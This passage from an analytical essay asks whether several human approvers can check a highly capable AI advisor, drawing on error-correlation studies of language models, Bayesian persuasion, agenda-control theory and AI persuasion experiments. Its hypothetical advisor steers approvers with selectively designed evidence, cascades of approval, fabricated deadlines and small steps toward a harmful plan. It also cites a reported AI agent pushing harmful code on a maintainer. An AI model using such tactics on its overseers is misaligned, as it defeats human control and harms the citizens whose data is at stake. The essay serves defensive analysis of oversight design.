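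Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured a *φ* of 0.39. At that level, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

| Panel of nine models | If errors were independent | Measured |
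|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 9 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | about 94% | 72% |
| Unanimous answers that were wrong | about 0.02% | 9.1% |
| Questions that all nine got wrong | under 0.1% | 5.1% |

The hardest questions explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and keeping just one model from each developer didn't help either.

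People did better. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were worth between four and six independent votes. But the test was biased in people's favour because the majority's answer was treated as correct, so a mistake made by most annotators would not have counted as a mistake.

These results are for majority votes. An approval chain should catch errors somewhat better, because a single refusal stops a proposal. Kohli's nine models were wrong about a third of the time on average, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1% of questions. If the questions had been proposals, a chain of all nine would have let through far fewer errors than a single model, though many more than nine independent models would have. It would also have blocked a lot of sound work, because all nine were right on only 29% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. At least one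 of 15 models answered 98.4% of legal questions correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong answer.

Kohli's panel included models that are no longer the strongest, but newer work gives little reason to expect better models to err more independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models. Adding five models that anyone can download to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. But the added models were less accurate, and more independent evidence did not always produce the most accurate majority. An approver may have to choose between a strong assistant that tends to make the same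 mistakes as the advisor and a weaker one that makes different mistakes.

Suppose the ministry's approvers all paste the file into an assistant that runs on the advisor's own model. If the advisor has made an honest mistake, the assistant will often repeat it. Kim and colleagues showed that when one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A deceptive advisor is a bigger problem, because it could predict which arguments the assistant would accept by considering which ones it would accept itself, and an assistant with the same training might share its aims. The tests described here measure honest errors on short questions with known answers, so they do not show how often a second copy of a deceptive advisor would expose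 the first. Kohli warns that results could differ for longer, open-ended work.

### When nobody can follow the plan

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks which are independent when an expert is somewhat more capable than its overseers would fail together if the expert were vastly more capable. Rost's example of a modest gap is a central bank, which legislatures hold to account by making it publish its reasoning, questioning its leaders and appointing new ones. One of these checks can be weak while the others stay strong, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face hard questions from legislators with their own economists.

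All three, however, require the overseers to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost imagines an AI system that has limited powers to govern but abilities far beyond those of any human institution. Its overseers could not follow its published reasoning, assess its answers or tell when it should be replaced. Their own understanding would then be a single point of failure for all three checks. The same could happen to the ministry's analyst, lawyer and security officer. They have different training and read different parts of the file, but this helps much less if none of them can work out what the plan would do.

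This argument is philosophical, and Rost offers no measurements. Part of it is true by definition, because Rost counts a gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep these checks working. It remains to be shown that a real system would open such a gap, and on which subjects. Rost answers a related objection, that standards from democratic theory were bound to condemn rule by a superior intelligence, by noting that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. But that does not establish where the threshold lies. Rost also declares an interest, as the director of an organisation that studies how to govern such systems.

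The argument applies less well to refusals based on money or law, because these don't always depend on understanding the whole plan. If the law requires land titles to stay on state premises, a lawyer who can't follow a plan can still refuse it if he can tell that it would move the titles elsewhere. Approvers can also refuse whatever they don't understand, but they would then lose the advisor's best ideas along with its worst.

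### How to test for independence

An institution can test whether its approvers use separate data by tracing each reason for approval to its source, then asking what would be left without the most important source. The CIA official who called the December 2002 meeting understood that without Curveball there would be one other human source "but not much more". That should have alarmed everyone who thought there were several. The agencies would have found it hard to repeat this exercise more widely because they had no system for tracking which finished reports relied on which sources. In the ministry, the exercise might show that the budget officer and the analyst took the same savings figure from the same annex. One of them should then recalculate the savings from the ministry's own invoices.

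A manager can test whether two approvers fail independently by giving them the same set of deliberately flawed proposals, having them decide without conferring, and counting how many flaws both miss. If each misses 30% of the flaws and both miss the same 25%, instead of the 9% expected from independent approvers, the second adds very little. Kohli's estimates became stable at around 200 questions. A ministry makes far fewer major decisions than that in a year, so it would have to plant flaws in old files to get enough cases. The test also covers only the kinds of flaw that the manager thinks to plant.

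Approvers that use different types of tools can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different kind of automated grader, and that the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident mistakes. Approvers' methods differ more when one reads the plan and another tries it on a few unimportant records, because the trial can fail in ways that the plan doesn't mention.

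Incentives are harder to separate, because approvers in one organisation often suffer for refusing the same requests. The commission found no political pressure on analysts over Iraq, but it heard that the US Energy Department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the war, CIA managers were slow to give up on Curveball, partly because of how doing so would look to their superiors.

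The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was under no such constraint when it examined documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The US embassy in Rome had received copies in October 2002, but the CIA had still not checked whether they were genuine when President Bush mentioned Iraq's search for African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The inspectors immediately concluded that the documents were forgeries. The documents contained misspellings and wrong job titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

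The ministry could show its plan to someone who would lose from it, such as the office that now keeps the land titles or a rival supplier. Either would have good reason to look for faults but also to exaggerate them, so someone else would have to check their findings.

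## Can one advisor persuade every approver?

The ministry's five approvers could use separate data and tools and still all sign because the same advisor persuaded each of them. Economists have worked out when five people with different jobs are hard to persuade at once and when they aren't. In their models, the number of approvers often matters less than how much evidence the strictest one demands and who chooses the evidence they all see.

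### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether anyone can gain by trying to persuade a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the persuader is doing and why. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely (by assumption, she convicts at exactly 50%). The judge and prosecutor share a starting belief, or *prior*, that the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty.

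The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts in 30% of cases. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions points to guilt for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows these figures. When the result points to guilt, she reasons that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. When it doesn't, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. She convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty.

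He can't push the figure any higher. A rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to her prior, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief, she should have raised it already. Call the prior *p*, the judge's threshold *t* and the chance of a conviction *q*. She convicts only when her belief is at least *t*, and in the remaining cases her belief cannot fall below zero. So *q* × *t* can be no more than *p*, which gives

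*q* ≤ *p* / *t* = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

The judge gains nothing from the evidence. She decides correctly for 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

An advisor is in much the same position as the prosecutor. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways of influencing what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier and giving them information. An advisor can only give information. In the ministry, it might choose which suppliers to compare, which years of costs to count and which department should hold a trial. Every figure in the file could be true, so an approver who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

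Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them. His frankness makes the remaining customers more willing to buy, ideally just enough that they do. An advisor could gain credibility in the same way by recommending against bad proposals.

### More judges, or stricter ones

Suppose now that five judges hear each case and all five must vote to convict. If they share the same prior and the same 50% threshold and see the same evidence, they all reach the same belief and vote the same way. The prosecutor still wins 60% of the time, so the four extra judges add no protection, even though no judge is lazy or defers to the others.

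If a judge who convicts only when guilt is at least 75% likely replaces one of the five, the prosecutor designs his investigation for her, because any evidence that satisfies her will satisfy her colleagues. The investigation can now point to guilt for only 10 of the 70 innocent defendants, and he wins 40% of cases. Bardhi and Guo (2018) prove in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* that, with any number of approvers judging the same fact, the persuader does exactly as well as if he faced only the most demanding one.

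More judges do help if they gather their own evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the original judge, when she sees a result that points to guilt, is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little extra information would be valuable to her. Suppose she can run a check that clears 70% of innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. The prosecutor's best plan is then to present no evidence, because a defendant her check doesn't clear is 59% likely to be guilty and she will convict. He wins 51% of cases. If there are five such judges and their checks are independent, an innocent defendant is convicted only if all five checks fail to clear him, and the prosecutor wins barely more often than if he had told the truth.

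| Judges, all of whom must agree | Prosecutor wins | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a threshold of 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Five with a threshold of 50%, same evidence | 60% | 30 |
| Five, one of them with a threshold of 75% | 40% | 10 |
| Five, one of them with a threshold of 90% | 33% | 3.3 |
| One with a threshold of 50% and her own check | 51% | 21 |
| Five with a threshold of 50%, each with her own check | 30.2% | 0.2 |

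In the last row, the multiplication on which the skeptical case depends returns, because the prosecutor no longer controls everything the judges see. An institution that can't arrange independent checks can still get a good deal of protection from a single strict approver. In this model, all the guilty defendants are still convicted under a stricter judge, because the prosecutor responds by investigating more accurately. In a ministry, better evidence may not exist or may cost too much, and then a strict approver will block good proposals along with bad ones.

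The approver also has to stay strict when the file arrives. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the judge could bind herself in advance to acquit whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor could do no better than reveal everything. But once she has seen evidence that makes guilt 60% likely, she would rather convict. A written standard could help the approver stay strict, if the ministry sets it before anyone knows which proposal it will apply to.

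### What the model assumes

The prosecutor commits himself to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and he reports the result honestly. A real advisor can leave things out or make them up. If its approvers trust it completely, it can get their approval every time. But if they suspect it, they will discount any claim they cannot verify, and it may do worse than the prosecutor.

The judge also understands how the prosecutor designed his investigation, but an approver who reads that a trial went well may not know that the advisor picked the one department where it was bound to go well. If the judge had wrongly believed that the investigation was always accurate, the prosecutor could have used one that always pointed to guilt, and she would have convicted all 100 defendants. So 60% is the limit for a rational judge who fully understands the method, and less careful approvers could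 be easier to persuade.

The example also favours the prosecutor by assuming that he knows the judge's prior and her threshold. His best investigation leaves no margin for error, so if her prior were really 25%, a result pointing to guilt would raise her belief to only 44%, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, while the judge does. A cautious prosecutor would aim above the threshold, but aiming for a belief of 60% would lower his conviction rate from 60% to 50%.

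This somewhat supports the skeptic's point that approvers have histories the advisor can't see. The lawyer who lost a case years ago may have a higher threshold than anyone would guess. But an advisor that has read ten years of her written opinions could guess better than a newcomer.

### Approvers with different concerns

Unlike the judges, who were all asking whether the defendant was guilty, the ministry's approvers each care about a different aspect of a project. Bardhi and Guo's main results are about groups like this, and compare two ways of presenting evidence to them. The persuader can give each approver evidence about her own aspect only, or run one comprehensive test that takes every aspect into account.

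Suppose that a proposal has five aspects, each reviewed by a different approver. Each aspect has a 30% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and each approver signs if her aspect is at least 50% likely to be sound. All five aspects are sound in 0.24% of proposals. If the advisor must give separate evidence on each aspect, it can persuade each approver 60% of the time, so all five sign 7.8% of the time.

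The advisor does far better with a single overall rating. It can rate a proposal "suitable" whenever at least three of the five aspects are sound, and about three-quarters of the time when exactly two are. On average, half of the aspects of the proposals with this rating are sound, but the approvers don't know which ones. Each approver therefore judges her own aspect 50% likely to be sound, and signs. The advisor gets all five signatures on 39% of proposals, five times as many as with separate evidence.

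The ministry's division of labour therefore protects it only if the evidence is divided too. A security officer who receives an overall risk score learns little about who could read the tax files. She needs a separate answer to that question, one that the state of the budget can't affect.

When the aspects are related, approvers learn from one another's decisions. Bardhi and Guo find that a persuader who can only give each approver separate evidence then treats them differently according to how strict they are. He may tell the strictest the whole truth about their own aspects and let them refuse when it is bad. He gives those in the middle partial information. The most lenient approve whatever evidence they receive, because they take the strict approvers' consent as good news about their own aspects. An advisor could therefore be completely honest with the security officer as part of a plan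 to win over everyone else.

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies the order in which the sponsor of a proposal should approach members of a group. It recommends giving selected information to key members first, so that they sway the rest in a "persuasion cascade". In the model, as Bardhi and Guo summarise it, examining a proposal takes effort, and a very doubtful approver won't bother because she expects to refuse anyway. But she may approve the proposal because a more open-minded colleague has examined and approved it.

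A sponsor can therefore sometimes do better with two approvers than with one, even though institutions add a second signature hoping for the opposite. In Bardhi and Guo's model, where examining evidence takes no effort, extra approvers never help the persuader. Caillaud and Tirole assume that it does take effort, which seems more realistic because real approvers are busy. In their model, the sponsor also gains when members have similar interests, because one member's approval is then stronger evidence for the others. The ministry could interrupt a cascade by having each approver record a decision before learning the others' decisions.

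### When a majority is enough

*Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg, 2015) shows that when a proposal can pass without everyone's consent, an expert can use information to manipulate the vote so that every voter is worse off on average.

Suppose three regional offices vote on proposals by majority. Each proposal gains two offices $1 million each and costs the third $3 million, and each office is the loser equally often. If the offices don't know who will lose, each expects to lose about $333,000 on average and votes no. If an advisor truthfully tells them which two will gain, those two vote yes. By doing this for every proposal, the advisor wins every vote, and all three offices get poorer over time. If the rule required unanimity, the losing office would block each proposal.

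Alonso and Câmara (2015), in *Persuading Voters*, find the same danger in a model where a politician designs public evidence. She tailors it to different winning coalitions, and under simple majority rule most voters may end up worse off. They work out when a majority would prefer a stricter rule, including unanimity. Schnakenberg, in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, considers an expert who has no verifiable evidence and can make any claim without penalty. She may still win the vote when all or most voters would have been better off hearing nothing.

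Bardhi and Guo have a more extreme result for rules short of unanimity. Under any such rule, a persuader wins every time if he can brief each voter privately and base each briefing on everything there is to know about the project. A strategic voter knows that her vote matters only when it would change the outcome. The persuader can arrange his briefings so that close votes happen almost only when the project is good for her, which makes voting yes always look safe. Nearly all votes are then lopsided, and bad projects pass along with good ones.

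Few real committee members reason like this, so the result is mostly a warning about private briefings. Such rules also have a simpler weakness that doesn't depend on this reasoning. If any three approvals out of five are enough, the advisor can ignore the two strictest approvers, and the third most lenient one limits what the advisor can get approved.

Laboratory experiments on committees, which used no AI, give a mixed picture of how people treat experts. *Corruption in Committees* (Morton and Tyran, 2014) found that members were less willing to abstain and let experts decide if the experts might be corrupt. This caution helped groups use their information better when the chance of corruption was low, but was too weak to make up for the damage corrupt experts did when the chance was high. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2015) concluded that expert opinion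 can be a "double-edged sword" for committees whose members also have information of their own.

### How well AI systems persuade people

In the models, the persuader is as effective as logically possible. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several reasons why an AI system might come closer to that limit than a dedicated human could. For example, an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, and it can take on whatever role suits the listener.

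Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers come mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

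| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to train for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as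 large as the AI's average.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to similar message lengths and response times, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one, was a very good predictor of how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

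An institution could use this by limiting the length of the advisor's memos and stopping approvers from discussing proposals with it in open-ended chats. The advisor would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but it would lose its advantage over one. Approvers can also check claims over several days with help from staff, while the participants had to judge them during a short conversation.

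An advisor who is modestly more persuasive with each approver can be much more likely to persuade all five. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If five opponents changed their minds independently at these rates, the AI would win over all five 2.5% of the time and the best human group 0.5% of the time. The AI's success rate would be more than five times as high with all five, compared with 1.4 times as high with one person. It would still fail to persuade at least one of the five in about 39 of 40 attempts, which partly supports the skeptic's view.

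When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters a great deal for an election or a long campaign. But an approver needs to be convinced only on the day she signs, and a contract remains in force even if she later changes her mind.

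Unlike a budget officer, the participants were also paid volunteers who had never dealt with the persuader before, and their answers had no consequences. Professional knowledge might make approvers harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic, though it did not disappear.

### Persuading people against their own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible at this task.

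They also explained why the usual tests of persuasion would be inconclusive. In some, participants only reported whether they believed a claim, which had no consequences for them. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without being persuaded, so getting them to donate is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment also tested donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

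This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, and that it can outperform professional canvassers. It doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a pound is a very small sacrifice, many donors are glad to have given, and the canvassers worked alone without software. A fair test would need participants who could lose something they cared about, and it would be hard to run ethically.

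Even if the prediction is right, it might not be very reassuring for an approval chain. The ministry's lawyer does not act against her own interest when she signs. If the supplier misuses the land titles in five years, the citizens will suffer most of the harm, and she may have retired. Approving may even be easier for her, because refusing means arguing with colleagues who want the savings. The prediction would be more reassuring if approvers were held personally responsible for harm that follows from what they sign, because they would then have a reason to resist.

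People with real authority sometimes refuse. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept harmful code, but human vigilance thwarted the attempt. One refusal is not enough to estimate how often other maintainers would refuse. The paper describes the danger that AI persuasion poses to human control as "not yet systematically studied". Hackenburg and colleagues' participants each decided alone and had no authority over anyone else, and the committee experiments involved no AI, so neither kind of study measures how often an AI could persuade five officials who can each refuse.

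## Can a harmful plan be built from steps that each win approval?

The advisor has so far sought five signatures on one large proposal, but it could make a series of small proposals instead. Over two years it might recommend that the ministry adopt the supplier's file format, keep a spare copy of the tax records on the supplier's computers, let staff log in through the supplier's system, and save money by not renewing the contract for its own ageing servers. The approvers ask sensible questions about each step and get true answers. By the time someone proposes moving the land titles to the supplier, the ministry has nowhere else to store them.

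### Who sees the whole plan?

Separation of duties divides knowledge as well as permissions. A clerk who controls the bank account doesn't see the invoices, which makes it harder for him to plan a theft. But an advisor that drafts every request knows how the steps fit together, while each approver may see only one of them. The lawyer who checked the file format had no reason to ask about the servers, and the budget officer who let the server contract lapse saw only that it would save money.

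A large plan may need very few of the people who carry it out to understand it, so the number of people involved may be less of an obstacle than the skeptic assumes. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, because their managers told them only what their jobs required. But they did know it was secret war work, and they trusted the government that ran it. Workers might not give an AI system's unexplained project the same trust.

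Showing every approver the whole plan would help a great deal against steps that look harmless but aren't. But where a majority can pass a proposal, people may still vote for a series of steps that leads to a bad result, even when everyone understands what each step does.

### Five votes that leave every voter poorer

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that a harmful plan can be built from steps that each win a majority vote. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers groups that vote by majority on options that differ in two or more respects, such as how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. In such a group, almost every option loses to some other option. The *agenda setter*, the person who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order, can therefore nearly always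 find a chain of proposals, each beating the one before, that leads from any starting point to any result. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the theorem to much more general preferences and notes that the chain can even end at a result that is worse for everyone.

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each have 30 units of money, and each wants as much as possible for herself. An advisor drafts every proposal and wants the money for its own cause, which starts with none.

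| | A | B | C | Advisor's cause | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 36 | 0 | 10 | 44 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 5 | 11 | 74 | B and C |
| Fourth proposal | 1 | 6 | 0 | 83 | A and B |
| Fifth proposal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 87 | A and C |

Each proposal takes a lot from one voter and gives a little to the other two. A voter who has just lost everything will vote yes for a small gain, so C, who had 30 units, soon votes yes for 10. The advisor's cause ends up with 87 of the 90 units. A has voted yes four times out of five and has 2 units left.

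If all three had to agree, C would have blocked the first proposal, which takes her from 30 to nothing. Any other proposal that gave something to the advisor's cause would also have failed, because the total is fixed at 90 and at least one voter would be left with less than she started with.

The advisor can succeed only if it knows what the voters want, and if they are willing to act on a gain of a single unit and judge each proposal without asking what will come next. A real person would probably start asking that after seeing A's holdings go from 36 to nothing in one vote.

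The plan also works only if the advisor alone can make proposals. At the end, all three voters would agree to go back to 30 each, so one motion from any of them would undo the whole sequence. Letting committee members make their own proposals is therefore a good defence, as long as nobody has spent the money yet. The ministry's records are a harder case, because the ministry cannot make the supplier forget what it has read.

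*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) examines how many steps such a chain would need. It represents each voter's favourite policy as a point on a map and assumes that she prefers whichever policy lies closest to it. A *median line* is any line across the map with no more than half the points on either side. If all the median lines met at one point, that point would beat every other. They usually don't, so the paper uses the smallest circle that touches all of them, called the "yolk", to measure how far the group is from having such a point.

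The smaller the yolk, the more steps it takes to lead the group away from the centre. Often the agenda would be impractically long, or the proposals would have to swing wildly. An AI system could draft the proposals quickly, but the committee would still have to vote on each one. This is reassuring for groups whose members want a compromise policy, but less so for people dividing money, since three rounds of voting are enough to take nearly all of it.

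### What if the voters look ahead?

Suppose the advisor has to publish its five proposals in advance, and the voters work out where each vote leads. A and B still accept the first, which raises them from 30 to 35 each. But A turns down the 36 units in the second proposal because the third would then pass and leave her with nothing. B refuses too, and they reject the rest. The advisor's cause gets 20 instead of 87, although C still loses everything.

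Real voters may need practice to vote strategically. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989), people voted through a fixed sequence of choices in a laboratory. They voted short-sightedly at first and more strategically with experience. Repeating meetings with the same preferences was more likely to encourage strategic voting than telling people how many voters held each preference. An official who approves office supplies every month could learn this way, but moving a country's records happens only once, which leaves no chance to practice.

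Looking ahead is also less useful if the advisor can change its proposals as it goes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote and can't commit to later ones. The voters are perfectly rational and know how many rounds there will be. Even so, the agenda setter gets her favourite result whenever the problem is "manipulable", as dividing money is, meaning that for every result except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

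In the example with three voters, each voter says yes only if she will end up with at least one more unit than if she says no, and there are three rounds. The advisor first proposes 31 units each for A and B and nothing for C. It then proposes 32 for A, nothing for B and 1 for C. Finally, it proposes nothing for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which leaves 87 for its cause.

In the first round, C can see that voting yes leads to the final split, where she has 2. If she and B vote no, the advisor can use the two remaining rounds to make the first two proposals, which would leave C with 1 and B with nothing. B and C therefore both vote yes, even though C knows that the current proposal takes away all she has.

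All three would be better off if they refused every proposal and kept 30 each. But they can't count on one another to keep refusing, because in the last round the advisor would offer two of them 31, and those two would accept. Everyone knows this from the start, so the three don't refuse together in the earlier rounds either.

If the money can be divided as finely as the advisor likes, it ends up with all of it. With *n* voters, of whom *q* must agree, Ali and colleagues prove that the number of rounds it needs is at most

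*n* / (*n* − *q*), rounded up.

For three voters and a majority of two, that is three rounds. For a committee of five that requires four votes, it is five. If all *n* must agree, the formula divides by zero, and the result does not apply because it requires that no single voter have a veto.

The advisor needs a last round to succeed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with four possible policies. With three or more rounds and a known end, the agenda setter gets her first choice. If the group can always reopen the question and starts from her least favourite policy, she gets only her third choice, because voters no longer believe that any policy she would like to change is final. She therefore gains by "inventing excuses" to set a deadline. When an advisor says that an offer expires on Friday,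 an approver might reasonably ask who chose the date.

These proofs assume perfectly informed voters, and nobody has tested them on officials and an AI advisor. Other assumptions in this literature favour the voters. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, points out that earlier work considered only one special type of agenda, while many real agendas in Congress are of other types. When it includes those types, it finds that agenda setters have more influence, even over strategic voters.

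### Restricting what may come to a vote

Parliaments in English-speaking countries normally include the existing policy in the last vote. Feld and colleagues note that the agenda setter can then get only a result that a majority prefers to the starting point. If the three voters had to choose at the end between receiving 2, 0 and 1 units and keeping their original 30 each, they would all keep the 30. The best the advisor could do is to give two of them 31 each and the third nothing, which leaves 28 for its cause.

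The table below shows the most the advisor's cause could get under different rules, assuming whole units and voters who say yes only if they gain at least one unit.

| Rule | Most the advisor's cause can get, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Majority, voters look one step ahead | 87 |
| Majority, voters look ahead, advisor adapts its proposals | 87 |
| Majority, voters look ahead, advisor publishes a fixed list | 57 |
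| Majority, with a last vote against the original split | 28 |
| Unanimity | 0 |

The easiest improvement is a final vote between the end result and the original split, since it requires no foresight and no veto. An institution could apply a similar check to a long series of approvals by periodically asking whether people prefer the cumulative result to the starting point. This check doesn't protect the minority, though, and it works only while going back is still possible.

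McKelvey's theorem also left open why real legislatures do not switch endlessly from one policy to another. In 1981 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued that legislatures are stable because their rules limit which options members can compare. These rules typically give each committee its own subject and restrict amendments to that subject. Shepsle and Weingast called the result a "structure-induced equilibrium".

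Voting on one subject at a time helps because the options then lie along a line. Suppose three officials are deciding only what share of the records to move, and their preferred shares are 20%, 40% and 70%. Once the share stands at 40%, two of the three will oppose any increase and two will oppose any decrease. The advisor can't win over one of them by offering a bigger budget in exchange, because the budget isn't part of the vote. Conversely, Ali and colleagues find that an agenda setter gains by bundling a decision with other issues, or with money she can move between voters.

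The starting point still matters. If the ministry has moved nothing and only the advisor may make proposals, the advisor can propose moving 79%. The official who wants 40% will accept, because 79% is slightly closer to 40% than zero is. She would do better if she could amend the proposal.

Shepsle and Weingast later concluded, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, that to control its own subject, a committee needs more than the right to make proposals and block changes at the outset. Other legislators can force out a bill that the committee is holding back, or amend what it proposes. Shepsle and Weingast argue that committees have power because their members also help settle the final text, which gives them a second chance to refuse. For the ministry, this suggests asking the security officer to sign the finished arrangement as well as the early step that first concerned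 her.

Dividing subjects among officials therefore makes it harder for the advisor to trade one official's interests against another's, but it also makes it more likely that nobody will see the combined effect of their separate decisions.

### What a veto protects

The ministry already requires all five signatures for its largest decisions. In the voting example, unanimity gave complete protection, but C knew exactly what she would lose, and the money was her own. Approvers often know less about the possible losses and have less of their own at stake.

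Suppose citizens without a vote hold another 90 units. The advisor proposes to give A, B and C 31 each, leave the citizens with nothing and send the remaining 87 to its cause. All three voters gain, so the proposal passes unanimously at the first attempt. The ministry's officials resemble these voters, because most of the information in the tax files and land titles belongs to other people. Unanimity would protect those people only if someone with a veto represented them and took the job seriously. A data protection authority or a parliamentary committee with opposition members might do this.

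An approver must also understand what she would lose. If C had believed that the first proposal would leave her with 31 units, she would have signed it. Money in an account is easy to count, but an official who gives up the ability to change suppliers may not feel the loss until the price rises five years later.

A veto also guarantees approvers only what they would have if they refused. Suppose a contract lapses and the three voters' holdings fall from 30 to 5 each. An offer of 6 each would then win all three votes, even if everything else went to the advisor's cause. In the ministry, the decision not to renew the server contract puts everyone who must later approve the move in this position. They can still refuse, but they would then have no working system. Decisions that remove a fallback therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the large proposals that follow them, though they usually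 look routine.

Requiring unanimity can also block reforms that would produce a net gain. A reform that would give A and B 30 units each and take one unit from C would fail unless somebody compensated C, who might hold out for much more than one unit.

### Rules that look at the total

People have long split large transactions into small ones, and regulators have responded with rules that add the pieces together. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must count several transactions as one if they know that all were made on the same day by or for the same person. European Union law requires public bodies to advertise large contracts across the EU, and forbids them to split a purchase so that it falls below the threshold without an objective reason. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly.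 The 5% includes earlier purchases, and investors who act together must count their shares as one holding.

These rules are suited to a highly capable advisor because officials don't have to work out its plan, only notice that a total has exceeded a limit. Suppose contracts under €100,000 need two signatures, and the advisor recommends seven related ones at €90,000 each. Taken separately, none reaches the minister. If the ministry adds them up, the second contract brings the total to €180,000, and all five approvers, including the minister, must review the whole series.

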